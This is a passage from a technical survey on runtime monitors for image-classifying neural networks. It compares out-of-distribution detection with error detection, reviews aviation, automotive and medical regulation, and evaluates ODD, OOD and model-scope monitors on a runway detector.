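They also recommend setting the threshold to accept 95% of the familiar images that the network classifies correctly. The usual rule accepts 95% of all familiar images, including those the network gets wrong. The recommended threshold is stricter because wrong answers tend to have lower confidence. It improved the detection of new classes for every score they tested, and most of the additional familiar images it rejected were ones the network had misclassified.

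Ignoring this distinction can make a detector reject correct answers. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) compared seven detectors on photographs of classes the network was not trained on and on damaged photographs that it had classified correctly. None of the seven could reject a large share of the new classes without also rejecting many of the correctly classified photographs.

### Selective classification

Judging a monitor by the network's errors predates both of these definitions. A selective classifier answers when its confidence score is high enough and otherwise abstains. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate on those answers. In the 10,000-image example, the perfect OOD detector gives 90% coverage and a selective risk of 5%, while the imperfect error monitor gives 91% coverage and a selective risk of 3.7%.

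How far a score falls short of the ideal depends on how well it orders inputs. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real classifiers with one that accepts all its correct answers before any wrong ones. If a is the network's overall accuracy and c the coverage, the best possible accuracy on accepted inputs is

$$\overline{\text{acc}}(a, c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a \\ a/c & \text{if } c > a \end{cases}$$

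The network in the example is 91.5% accurate overall, so a perfect ordering would leave no errors at 90% coverage. The perfect OOD detector reaches only 95% accuracy at that coverage.

Rescaling confidence to match the true error rate does little to close this gap. If rescaling raises or lowers the scores without changing their order, the classifier still accepts the same inputs at each coverage level. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests on CIFAR-100, averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because it changed the order of the scores.

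According to *ShiftGuard* (2026), Geifman and El-Yaniv developed an algorithm that uses a confidence interval for the error rate to choose a threshold with a guaranteed limit on selective risk. Like any guarantee from a held-out test, this one holds only if later inputs come from the same distribution as the tuning images.

### Failure detection across many kinds of shift

Research on selective classification mostly used familiar test images, while research on OOD detection mostly used new classes. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) noticed in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that researchers in both fields said their purpose was to catch a classifier's failures, but never compared their methods. They object that OOD researchers test against an "outlier label", which is the same for every classifier, when that purpose calls for a "failure label", which records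 whether the classifier being tested was wrong.

They compared methods from both fields on familiar images, damaged images, unfamiliar varieties of known classes and new classes. Their measure was AURC, the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage, where lower is better. The table shows some of their results for a vision transformer, a type of image network:

| Test | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
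|---|---|---|
| Tumour slides from a new hospital | 6.3% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 images, damaged | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-100 with new classes from TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |

No published method beat softmax-based confidence scores across the whole range. OOD methods did best on new classes that looked very different from the training data, but they lost most of that advantage when the new classes resembled the known ones. A more recent summary in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) likewise reports that elaborate scores rarely detect errors better than simple ones.

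Some earlier comparisons may have underestimated the softmax baseline because of a rounding problem. A very confident network gives many images a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1, so those images can no longer be ranked. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues stored the probabilities with 64 bits instead of 32, and this change alone raised the AUROC for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones from 0.86 to 0.95.

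Some of the same researchers later showed, in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024), that AURC gives too much weight to the most confident errors. Suppose a classifier makes one error on 100 images. If the error is its most confident answer, the selective risk is 1 when the classifier answers one image, 1/2 when it answers two, and so on. The average over all 100 levels of coverage is about 0.052. If the error ranks 50th in confidence, the average is about 0.007, roughly one seventh as much.

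Their alternative divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs, rather than by the number of accepted inputs. When every error is equally harmful, this is the residual hazard. Averaged over all levels of coverage, the most confident error counts only about twice as much under this measure as the one ranked 50th. Switching to this measure substantially changed the ranking of 13 scores on five of six datasets, so choosing to count errors does not fully determine which monitor is best.

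### Errors as a stand-in for harm

Counting errors is a simplification, because some errors matter more than others. For example, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues note that reading a 30 speed limit sign as 20 is less dangerous than reading a stop sign as a 30 limit.

They tested the difference with a simulated car that brakes when its network detects a pedestrian ahead. They ran the same scene 53 times with smoke, sun flare, noise and other faults in the camera image. The monitor stopped the car if the contrast was too low or if detected objects appeared implausibly suddenly. The results depended heavily on what the researchers counted:

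| What counts as a failure | SG | RH | AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detection error in a frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| A collision with the pedestrian | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught three quarters of the detection errors with little downside. It also prevented half of the collisions, but it cut the time the car spent driving by 80%. That reduction is partly due to the simulation, in which the car never started again after stopping. A real car could drive on after a false alarm, though sudden stops can also be dangerous.

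Rejecting a correct answer can also make a system less safe. In a test on emergency landings, a drone's network proposed landing zones and a monitor rejected any that looked dangerous. If the monitor rejected a safe zone, the remaining options could be worse. Safety gain was 0.805 and residual hazard 0.195 when measured by wrong candidates, but 0.108 and 0.212 when measured by where the drone would have landed. Ferreira and colleagues therefore recommend testing monitors as part of the whole system, for instance by replaying a scenario with and without the monitor.

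### Reasons to keep OOD detection

The case for OMS detection is strongest when engineers have labelled images from the conditions the system will meet. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues accept that their measures need a test set representative of operation, and write that any claim to have one would require strong justification. No such test set exists for conditions nobody anticipated. Images also arrive unlabelled in operation, so engineers can't directly see that the network's error rate has doubled, but they can see that twice as many images look unfamiliar.

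This is a good reason to measure unfamiliarity in operation, but not a reason to prefer OOD labels when choosing a monitor beforehand. Where labelled images exist, engineers can still check whether a measure of unfamiliarity catches errors.

A more basic objection is that a right answer on an unfamiliar input may be luck. Some networks in the WILDS tumour tests were right on only half the slides from a new hospital, which is no better than guessing. An OOD detector that rejected every slide from that hospital would have an availability cost of 0.5, even though a doctor would lose no useful information.

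Luck produces fewer correct answers when there are many classes. The ResNet classified 36% of renditions correctly when choosing among 200 classes, where guessing would get 0.5% right. To separate luck from skill, engineers could judge each answer by how often the network is right on similar inputs. But they would then have to decide which inputs count as similar, and OMS detection was appealing because it avoided that decision.

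Some changes to an input also make the question unanswerable. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that covariate shift can make a task ill-posed even though the set of possible labels has not changed, and that a detector should then reject the input. For example, a picture may be so blurred that it no longer shows whether a lesion is benign. The test set still contains the label from the sharp original, so a network that happens to output that label is scored as correct.

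Error detectors are also fitted to familiar data, so they may fail on unfamiliar inputs just as the network does. Rabanser and Papernot found that damaging CIFAR-10 images more severely widened the gap between real and ideal selective classifiers, as did using tumour slides from a new hospital. They conclude that selective classifiers need either a more robust ordering or a safeguard that detects distribution shift.

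Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a similar failure when they tested classifiers built on 16 image networks on satellite and aerial images with simulated cloud. Rejecting the least confident 10% of predictions raised accuracy on the rest when the images were clear, but this benefit disappeared as the cloud thickened. This was partly because accuracy under the heaviest cloud was only 15%, so rejecting a tenth of the images could have raised it to at most 16.7%, even if confidence had ranked every error below every correct prediction. The confidence ranking also got worse, with its average excess of selective risk over a perfect ranking rising from 0.038 on clear images to 0.201.

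Lehmann and colleagues suggest basing rejection on the network's internal features instead, as many OOD detectors do, but they did not test whether this would help. In Bomatter and Gouk's EEG study, using an OOD detector restored accuracy, while rejecting the least confident recordings barely helped.

Confidence and unfamiliarity can therefore catch different errors, which is a reason to combine them, but each monitor also adds its own false alarms. When Dario and colleagues combined three kinds of monitor on their runway network, they caught about half of the errors at an availability cost of about 0.3 (see "Three boundaries compared on a runway detector"). *TrustLoRA* (2025) instead adapts the classifier itself to detect failures. It describes the same difficulty, that familiar classes are hard to distinguish from new ones once their appearance changes.

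## What safety authorities ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) mainly asks manufacturers for a check against the operational design domain (ODD), the written set of conditions under which a machine-learned component should work. It suggests out-of-distribution (OOD) detection as one way to make that check when the inputs are images, although papers on runtime monitoring often cite the agency as calling for OOD detection. Regulators of cars and medical devices also rely more on written limits and measured performance than on the training distribution.

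### The argument in the CoDANN reports

EASA's position grew out of two joint projects with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight software using neural networks. Both projects were called *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN). When EASA announced the first report in 2020, it described the report as a major step towards defining "learning assurance", its term for showing that engineers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven training process.

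The first project used a camera-based landing aid as its example. The second, which ran from July 2020 to May 2021, used a system that spots other aircraft in camera images. Its final report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), restates the first project's reasoning and develops its treatment of OOD detection. Neither project committed EASA to approving anything. Daedalean had a commercial interest in a workable route to approval for neural networks.

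Conventional assurance depends heavily on tracing code back to written requirements. Nobody writes the function that a trained network computes, so the evidence has to come from data. Let X be the operational space, meaning the inputs the system should handle together with how often each occurs. With f for the network, Ω for the correct answer and m for a measure of error, the guarantee has the form

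$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim X}\big[m(\Omega(x), f(x))\big] \;<\; E_{\text{in}} + \varepsilon$$

Here E_in is the error measured during development, and ε is a margin that shrinks as the amount of data grows (see "Why performance guarantees stop at the training distribution"). The left-hand side is an average over inputs from X, so the bound limits the error in service only if the training, validation and test data and the inputs the system receives in flight are all independent draws from X.

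Either condition can fail without the other. Suppose X consists of daylight approaches in Switzerland year-round. If the engineers take all their pictures in summer, the design data do not come from X, even if every later flight does. If an operator flies at night, the operational data do not come from X, even if the design data do. A runtime OOD detector can help with night flying, but it helps less with the missing winter pictures, which the engineers should have noticed before training.

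Consecutive camera frames in flight are nearly identical, so it is hard to treat them as independent. Cima and colleagues note that where training data were sparse in the operational space, an error in one frame makes an error in the next more likely, and software that smooths the output over time may not remove these errors.

They also point out that the average error rate can be low even when the network performs poorly in part of the space. Suppose dusk makes up 5% of X, and the network's error rate is 30% at dusk and about 0.5% otherwise. The average is about 2%, which may satisfy the requirement, but the error rate for a pilot landing at dusk is still 30%. The dusk pictures are all in-distribution, so an ideal OOD detector accepts them. They therefore want engineers to test separate regions of the operational space as well as the whole.

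### A test that can find a mismatch but not prove a match

A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, and statistical tests that compare distributions work badly with so many. Cima and colleagues therefore propose reducing each image to a few numbers with a function π, called a projection, and comparing those. If a dataset D consists of independent draws from X, then its projection consists of independent draws from the projection of X:

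$$D \text{ i.i.d. in } X \;\Longrightarrow\; \pi(D) \text{ i.i.d. in } \pi(X)$$

If π returns the average brightness, and the brightness of the pictures in service does not follow the expected distribution, the pictures cannot be a fair sample of X. If the brightness does follow it, the pictures may still differ from X in other ways. For example, the sharp noon photograph of a road that resembles a runway would pass this test.

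The choice of projection can determine whether a test reveals a flaw in the data. In an old story, which Cima and colleagues call folklore, a tank detector learned to recognise the time of day instead of the tanks. Its data might have been 1,000 photographs, 500 with a tank, all taken in the morning, and 500 without one, all taken in the afternoon. Each property is evenly split, so a test on either one alone shows no problem. A test on both together shows 500 photographs in each of two combinations and none in the other two, whereas a balanced set would have 250 in each of the four.

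Engineers can choose the projection by hand, using quantities such as altitude, location and time of day. The expected distribution of these quantities often follows from the system's operating plan, and an inspector can understand the result. For camera systems, Cima and colleagues add image quality measures such as brightness, contrast (the standard deviation of the pixel values) and entropy, which indicates how much texture an image has. They also suggest computing these for separate parts of the image, since glare in one corner may hide an aircraft while the image as a whole looks normal.

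Hand-picked quantities cover only the problems people anticipated. Adjusting the image can also hide a problem. If software brightens a very dark image to the usual level, the image passes the brightness test but still contains less detail than one taken in good light. In Cima and colleagues' terms, the departure has moved to another parameter, which nobody may be tracking.

The alternative is to learn the projection from data. An autoencoder, for example, is a network that compresses an image to a short code and tries to restore the image from it. The restoration error on test images indicates how much the code leaves out, which is hard to measure for a list written by hand. But engineers struggle to work out which codes are possible and how often each should occur, so they lack a clear description of normal to test against. A low restoration error on a new image is also not strong evidence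 that the image is normal, since generative models can restore unfamiliar textures well.

Cima and colleagues accept that some OOD inputs will get past any such test, and ask for a careful estimate of how many. If one image in a thousand is OOD and the detector misses a quarter of those, then one image in 4,000 reaches the network without any guarantee that the network will handle it correctly. Engineers can't estimate either rate from the in-distribution data they have, because both rates depend on inputs they did not foresee.

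### The case against relying on a monitor

EASA does not recognise ASTM F3269-17, an industry standard for drones, as an acceptable means of compliance. The standard describes a design in which a complex function that nobody has assured controls the aircraft while a trusted monitor checks it. When some measure of safety drops too low, a switch gives control to a simpler, trusted recovery function. If the monitor could catch every failure, engineers might not need to assure a neural network used this way, but Cima and colleagues give several reasons for doubting the approach.

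The recovery function may be the hardest thing to build. A taxiing aircraft can brake, though stopping on an active runway may be dangerous. In flight, there may be no simple safe action.

To recognise danger, a monitor may also need to be as complex as the system it checks. For example, to notice that a traffic detector has missed an aircraft, the monitor must itself detect the aircraft. Cima and colleagues argue that once a monitor is that complex, engineers would probably get a more reliable system by putting the same effort into the network instead.

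Handing over control creates new interactions and can produce behaviour that is difficult to analyse. The combined system may end up less safe than the original. In a footnote, Cima and colleagues give Three Mile Island and Chernobyl as failures of this kind of architecture, triggered by maintenance and safety testing.

Finally, even a perfect monitor only detects failures and does not make them less frequent. If a landing aid fails on one approach in ten, the monitor can keep the wrong guidance from the pilots, but they still land without the aid's guidance one time in ten.

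The argument about complexity is weaker for a monitor that doesn't have to repeat the network's task. A monitor may be able to detect fog just by measuring contrast, even though finding a runway in fog is hard. But when a road looks like a runway, telling the two apart is most of the network's task, so the argument applies in full.

Cima and colleagues call OOD detection an essential component of learning assurance, because it checks the assumption on which the guarantee rests. They also treat the detector as a safety monitor that needs the same kind of statistical analysis as the network. They propose that the network, the software that tracks objects over time and the OOD monitor together receive a high assurance level, which engineers may not lower by adding another safety monitor around them. By contrast, the designers of an automated taxiing system that Cima and colleagues describe considered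 their OOD detector "not a trusted component" and did not rely on it for safety.

Their hazard analysis of the traffic-detection system shows how valuable a working monitor can be. It rates the consequences of wrong traffic information as follows:

| Use of the system | Someone or something detects the error | The error goes unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Advising a pilot | minor | major, or hazardous if another aircraft is a threat |
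| Flying without a pilot | hazardous | catastrophic |

Detecting the error makes the outcome less severe in both uses. For the aircraft without a pilot, the outcome is still hazardous, because the aircraft can no longer detect other traffic and one more unlucky event would be enough to cause a collision. A monitor therefore lowers the reliability required of the network, but the network's failures still matter.

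### The operational design domain in EASA's concept paper

In March 2024, EASA (2024) published Issue 2 of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Level 1 systems assist a person, and Level 2 systems can also decide and act under human oversight. EASA describes the paper as a first set of usable objectives that anticipate future requirements but are not definitive guidance. The objectives apply only to models that stop learning before approval.

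EASA also limits how critical the applications can be. Aviation engineers assign development assurance levels according to how severe the effects of a part's failure could be: A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major and D for minor. EASA will initially not accept any machine-learned component that contains a level A or B item. For unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels, it will accept only level D. Its reasons are limited operating experience and the lack of agreed methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives. The traffic detector in the CoDANN report would normally need level B because its unnoticed errors can be hazardous, so it would be excluded even as an adviser to a pilot.

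The concept paper defines two operating domains. The operational domain (OD) covers the whole system's operating conditions. The ODD refines it for the machine-learned component, using more detailed parameters such as the blur that vibration causes in a particular camera. Its ranges are usually the same as the OD's or narrower, for instance with stricter weather limits. They may occasionally be wider, when training on more varied data improves the model.

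Each ODD parameter has a range and a distribution, and the range of one may depend on the value of another. For example, a landing system might accept a height of 300 metres far from the runway but not close to it. EASA wants experts to check whether the list of parameters is complete and correct, including those that people can only describe in words, such as weather.

OOD data has a separate definition, as data sampled from a different distribution than the training set. EASA adds that data collected at another time, and possibly under different conditions, is likely to be OOD. Taken literally, this covers a large share of the system's inputs in service, since all of them arrive after training. The ODD, in contrast, is a design decision, and an input can be inside it without resembling any training image.

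EASA has two more terms for inputs that do not fit the specification. The examples below assume a landing system whose ODD requires daylight and a visibility of at least 5 kilometres:

| Term | EASA's meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier | outside the range of at least one ODD parameter | an approach in 2 kilometres of visibility |
| Novelty | inside every listed range, but would be outside if the engineers had listed a parameter they left out | glare from snow, when no parameter covers glare |
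| OOD data | sampled from a different distribution than the training data | either of these, if the training set has no such pictures |

A monitor that compares the listed parameters with their ranges catches every outlier it can measure but accepts every novelty. A detector that works from the image could therefore add most by catching novelties. These are also the hardest case to prepare for, because engineers can add any missing parameter they can name to the ODD, so the remaining novelties involve parameters they have not identified.

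*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, by Werner (2026) of the German Aerospace Center, finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to define operational design domains (ODDs) and trace each one to the network's design. This gap is serious because engineers use the ODD to select training data and decide what the monitor should check.

### Whether EASA asks for OOD detection

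The numbered objectives in the concept paper say what an applicant for approval should do. Several of them concern monitoring:

| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| DA-02 | write down requirements for the component, including ODD monitoring, performance monitoring, detection of OOD inputs and data recording |
| EXP-04 | give the system a way to indicate its confidence in the component's output |
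| EXP-05 | let the system monitor whether its inputs are within the ODD, in both range and distribution |
| EXP-06 | let it monitor whether its outputs are within the specified performance limits |
| EXP-07 | let it monitor whether the confidence is within the specified limits |
| EXP-08 | record the results of this monitoring |

The papers that cite EASA have a basis in objective DA-02, which explicitly names the detection of OOD inputs. But under DA-02, applicants only have to capture a requirement, and there is no standard for how much the detector must catch. The objectives on system design refer to the ODD, performance and confidence.

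EASA wants a check against the limits of the ODD. In its discussion of safety assessment, it expects that this could be relatively easy for simple inputs, such as a table of sensor readings, but could be much harder for images, video and language. For these, it writes that techniques such as an OOD discriminator "could be envisaged".

The word "distribution" in EXP-05 makes this a stricter check than comparing each input with a list of limits. Suppose the ODD of the network with a 30% error rate at dusk allows dusk landings but expects them to make up 5% of the total. An airline that makes 60% of its landings at dusk would stay within the permitted range on every flight, but its average error rate would be about 18% instead of 2%.

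No monitor could detect this from one picture, because a picture taken at dusk is acceptable. After 20 landings it would be obvious. If only 5% of landings were at dusk, the chance of 12 or more dusk landings in 20 would be about 2 in 100 billion. EASA therefore also asks applicants to record data in service and to set thresholds in advance for checking that the design assumptions still hold. It gives distribution shift as one example of what to look for. This check can prompt retraining or a tighter ODD, but it comes too late to protect the flights that revealed the problem.

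How the system should respond to an unusual input depends on which domain the input has left. Inside the ODD, the network should perform as specified. If an input is outside the ODD but inside the OD, EASA expects the component to have some way to keep delivering its function. Outside the OD, the function is no longer possible, and alerts and procedures have to keep the operation safe. A single OOD score does not distinguish these cases, so a system that used one would still need to measure the operating conditions.

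EXP-06 and EXP-07 are closer to error detection than to OOD detection because they concern the network's outputs. Inputs in service are unlabelled, so a monitor has to assess performance indirectly, for instance by detecting that the predicted runway jumps sideways between two frames.

EASA also expects a system to keep working on some unfamiliar inputs without rejecting them. It defines robustness as maintaining performance under all foreseeable conditions, including adverse ones such as OOD cases. A landing aid that rejected every unfamiliar image might satisfy an OOD benchmark but fail the robustness objective.

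### From guidance to rules

EASA began turning the guidance into rules on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). The public had three months to comment (AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2025). EASA describes the proposal as a set of detailed specifications on "AI trustworthiness" that responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

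EASA's summary mentions neither the ODD nor OOD detection. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, lists the operational domain, AI-based risk assessment and human-centric design among the proposal's main subjects. This suggests that the operational domain is still central to EASA's approach, but it does not show that the proposal requires an OOD detector.

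The proposal is the first of two stages. It sets out general specifications, which the second stage is to apply to particular areas of aviation. EASA's terms of reference for the work cover aircraft designers, airlines, maintenance firms, air traffic services and training organisations, which use AI in very different ways. For example, a check that suits a cockpit camera may make little sense for software that schedules inspections.

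EASA was still preparing the second stage in September 2026, when *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was moving towards domain-specific requirements. Waller's presentation, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, places the rulemaking in a phase that runs from 2024 to 2027 and also includes a third issue of the concept paper.

Much of the technical detail is meant to come from industry. Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, have been writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, numbered ED-324 and ARP6983. In the concept paper, EASA treated the standard as unfinished and planned to refine its methods of compliance as work on it progressed. EASA also wanted industry standards to specify how applicants should define ODD parameters, so the joint standard matters for monitoring even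 if it prescribes no particular detector.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has done similar work, publishing a report with Daedalean in 2022 on a neural network that guides small aircraft to a runway. According to Daedalean, the project included flight tests and examined whether the learning assurance process from the CoDANN reports could satisfy the FAA's intent.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) favours starting with lower-risk uses and gaining experience before moving to more critical ones. It separates systems that are fixed after training from systems that keep learning in service. The roadmap sets out principles and planned work but contains no technical requirement for ODD or OOD monitoring, so it is weaker evidence than EASA's concept paper that aviation authorities want OOD detectors.

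### Cars

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, concerns the safety of a car's intended functionality. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design is inadequate for the situation, as when a camera system misses a pedestrian against a low sun. The standard's term for such a situation is a triggering condition. Engineers look for scenarios in which the car behaves dangerously, including ones not yet known, and work to make the remaining risk acceptable. They can improve the system, restrict where it operates or have it return control to the driver.

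A triggering condition need not be an OOD input, because low sun can be common in the training data and still cause errors. The standard addresses hazardous behaviour, so it is closer to the harm-based measures in "Detecting unfamiliar inputs versus detecting errors" than to a test of familiarity. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification published in 2024, extends this work to AI in road vehicles. It covers datasets, testing and measures during operation, so it also includes much more than a detector at the network's input.

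UN Regulation No. 157 applies to systems that drive a car within its lane while the driver does something else. Manufacturers must declare the types of situation in which the system will prompt the driver to take over, and the system must detect them. The system also needs a strategy for conditions that shorten the range of its sensors, such as slowing down in poor visibility or not switching on. An OOD detector could help with these checks on operating conditions and sensors, but the regulation does not require a comparison with training data.

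In California, a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) defines where a company's driverless cars may operate. Draft DMV rules include a separate application for companies that want to change those operational parameters. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, heavy driverless vehicles may not use local roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, except to reach their operational design domain.

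A regulator could also narrow the domain after an incident. For example, if several of a company's driverless cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway, the state could bar the company's cars from all freeways. The state would not need to know whether such closures were rare in the training data, because the ban would depend only on what the cars did and on the type of road.

A ban on freeway driving is easy to state and enforce, but it rules out ordinary freeway trips along with the dangerous ones. A permit that allowed freeways without further conditions would also allow driving on a freeway with a closure. EASA would call the closure a novelty unless the definition of the domain included it.

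A US Senate bill would require manufacturers to define the operational design domain (ODD) of each driving system, submit the definition to the federal road safety regulator and publish it, according to Congress.wiki's summary, *Stay in Your Lane Act*. They would also have to ensure that the system does not operate outside its ODD. The bill has not become law. The summary lists duties about the declared operating conditions but none about the data used to develop the system.

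### Medical devices and the EU AI Act

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assesses a medical device for a stated intended use. If the FDA has cleared software for chest X-rays of adults, using it on a child's X-ray is outside the intended use, even if the network would read the image correctly. An adult's X-ray from an unfamiliar scanner may be within the intended use and still differ from the training images.

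In 2021 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts issued ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. One is that data should represent the intended patient population. Another is that manufacturers should be able to monitor the performance of models in use and should control the risks of retraining them. It lists dataset drift as an example of what can degrade a model. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices also covers drift and performance monitoring.

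Monitoring for drift covers many patients at once. A hospital may discover after some months that accuracy has fallen, even though no detector withheld a result. An OOD detector can complement this monitoring by checking inputs one at a time, since a single poor input also matters. Cima and colleagues mention that varying image conditions were one of the difficulties when Google and its partners introduced a system for diagnosing diabetic eye disease in clinics. But the FDA's principles concern performance and drift, and they do not call for an OOD detector.

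The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements based on a system's intended purpose. Under Article 10, the data for a high-risk system must be relevant and sufficiently representative for that purpose and take into account the setting in which people will use the system. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system watch for anomalies and unexpected performance. Under Article 15, the system must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those in its surroundings. Providers can do this with backups or fail-safe plans.

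The Act applies to aviation indirectly. Under Article 108, the European Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. This is why EASA refers to the Act in its proposal. In June 2026, the EU Council gave final approval to amendments that streamline some of the Act's rules, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported.

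The Act as adopted does not mention OOD detection. Its nearest equivalent is in recital 75, which is part of the introductory text and creates no duties of its own. The recital lists, as one possible measure, a mechanism that safely stops a system when it meets certain anomalies or operates "outside certain predetermined boundaries". A provider could do this by switching off a camera system when the light falls below a fixed level, without modelling the training distribution.

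## Three boundaries compared on a runway detector

An aircraft's camera can take a picture unlike any in the training data even within the aircraft's approved operating conditions, and the network may still find the runway in it. Dario and colleagues built one monitor each for the operational design domain (ODD), the training distribution and the model scope, and tested all three on the same runway detector. They graded each monitor by the network errors it caught. On ordinary pictures, being outside the ODD or unlike the training data had little to do with whether the network was wrong.

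### Three regions and what the diagram leaves out

In their diagram, the ODD, the in-distribution region and the model scope (the images the network gets right) are all sets of images. Dario and colleagues draw the in-distribution region entirely inside the ODD. The model scope is also inside the ODD and partly overlaps the in-distribution region. Dangerous inputs then fall into three groups:

- ODD violations are outside the ODD.
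- OOD threats are inside the ODD but outside the in-distribution region.
- In-distribution errors resemble the training data, but the network gets them wrong.

They acknowledge that this is a simplification. In theory the ODD and the training distribution are unrelated, so an image can resemble the training data and still violate the ODD. They draw one inside the other because engineers are supposed to specify the ODD first and then collect training data that represents it. A network can also give correct outputs for inputs outside its ODD, but they leave these cases out because the network should never receive such inputs.

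Their own data did not match the diagram, because only 7,868 of the 12,212 synthetic training images (64%) in LARD, a public dataset of runway pictures, were inside the ODD. They removed the other 4,344 before training. Keeping them would have extended the network's training distribution well beyond its approved conditions.

### Reserving the term "OOD monitor" for input checks

Dario and colleagues also propose classifying monitors by the data they use. An ODD monitor checks rules about operating conditions, usually using other sensors, and engineers can verify and certify these rules. An OOD monitor uses only the network's input, possibly with metadata. Any monitor that uses the network's internal features or output is an out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor, which is meant to catch errors. They classify monitors this way because an unusual internal feature can mean either that the picture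 is unusual or that the network has misread an ordinary one.

This would rename most existing OOD detectors as OMS monitors, including softmax confidence, the energy score, and Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances in the network's features. Researchers would have to test how well these monitors detect the network's errors.

The proposal makes alarms easier to interpret, but its distinction between OMS and OOD monitors is somewhat arbitrary. Mahalanobis distance counts as an OMS monitor if it uses the runway network's own features, but as an OOD monitor if it uses features from a separate image network, even though that network can also make errors on images.

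### The network and its monitors

The ODD comes from Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, who describe a normal landing approach by six ranges:

| Parameter | Allowed range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical angle of the path | 2.2° to 3.8° |
| Sideways angle from the centreline | up to 4° either way |
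| Roll | up to 10° either way |
| Pitch | 8° nose-down to level |
| Yaw | up to 10° either way |

The ODD also requires standard runway markings, a fully visible runway, clear daylight and no adverse weather. The monitor checks only the six ranges, because the dataset records the aircraft's position and attitude for each image but not the weather. In flight, a GPS receiver and motion sensors could supply the same values.

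A foggy approach therefore falls outside the written ODD but passes the ODD check. Dario and colleagues use fog to test their OOD monitor, although fog is an ODD violation under their own definitions.

The OOD monitor computes four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of texture) and the amount of edges. It fits a curve to the training values of each property and sets cut-offs near the ends, for example at 1%. It rejects an image if any value falls outside its cut-offs.

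The OMS monitor is similar to Outside-the-Box. It takes features from the layer just before the output, draws boxes around the features of correct detections only, and rejects a detection whose features fall outside every box.

The network is YOLOv5-n, a small, fast object detector. A detection counts as correct only if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes is at least 70% of the total area they cover. Suppose the true box is 20 pixels high, and the predicted box is the same size but 4 pixels too low. They share 16 of the 24 rows of pixels they cover, or 67%, so the detection counts as an error, though it would be correct under the more common 50% rule. Some of the errors below may therefore be cases where the detector found the runway but placed the box slightly off.

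### Results on normal pictures

The normal test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which appeared in training. The table gives the safety gain (SG, errors caught), residual hazard (RH, errors missed) and availability cost (AC, correct answers rejected) as shares of all images. The last two columns follow from these figures.

| Monitors | SG | RH | AC | Error rate among rejected images | Error rate among accepted images |
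|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% | 18.1% |
| ODD and OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27% | 17.6% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors roughly halved the residual hazard, from 0.202 to 0.105, but they rejected 41% of the images to do it. Rejecting the same number at random would have reduced the hazard to about 0.120, so the monitors caught only about 32 more errors than random rejection. When the system gave an answer, it was still wrong 17.7% of the time.

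The ODD and OOD monitors did little better than chance. The images they rejected had almost the same error rate as the whole test set, and the small differences could easily be due to random variation. The OMS monitor was clearly better, since the error rate among the images it rejected was 38%. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two did not reduce the error rate among accepted images.

The monitors' separate safety gains add up to 0.127, and their combined gain is 0.097. If the monitors caught errors independently of one another, the combined gain would be about 0.102. The small overlap is therefore no evidence that each monitor finds its own kind of error, although Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other because the combined gain is close to the sum.

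The network was right on 78% of the images outside the approach ranges and 80% of those inside, so its model scope extends well beyond its ODD. The ODD monitor therefore rejects many correct answers, but this loss of availability is arguably not a drawback, because the system isn't approved to operate outside the ODD. A fifth of the test images were outside the ranges because of how the dataset was built, so this share doesn't indicate how often aircraft stray from the approach.

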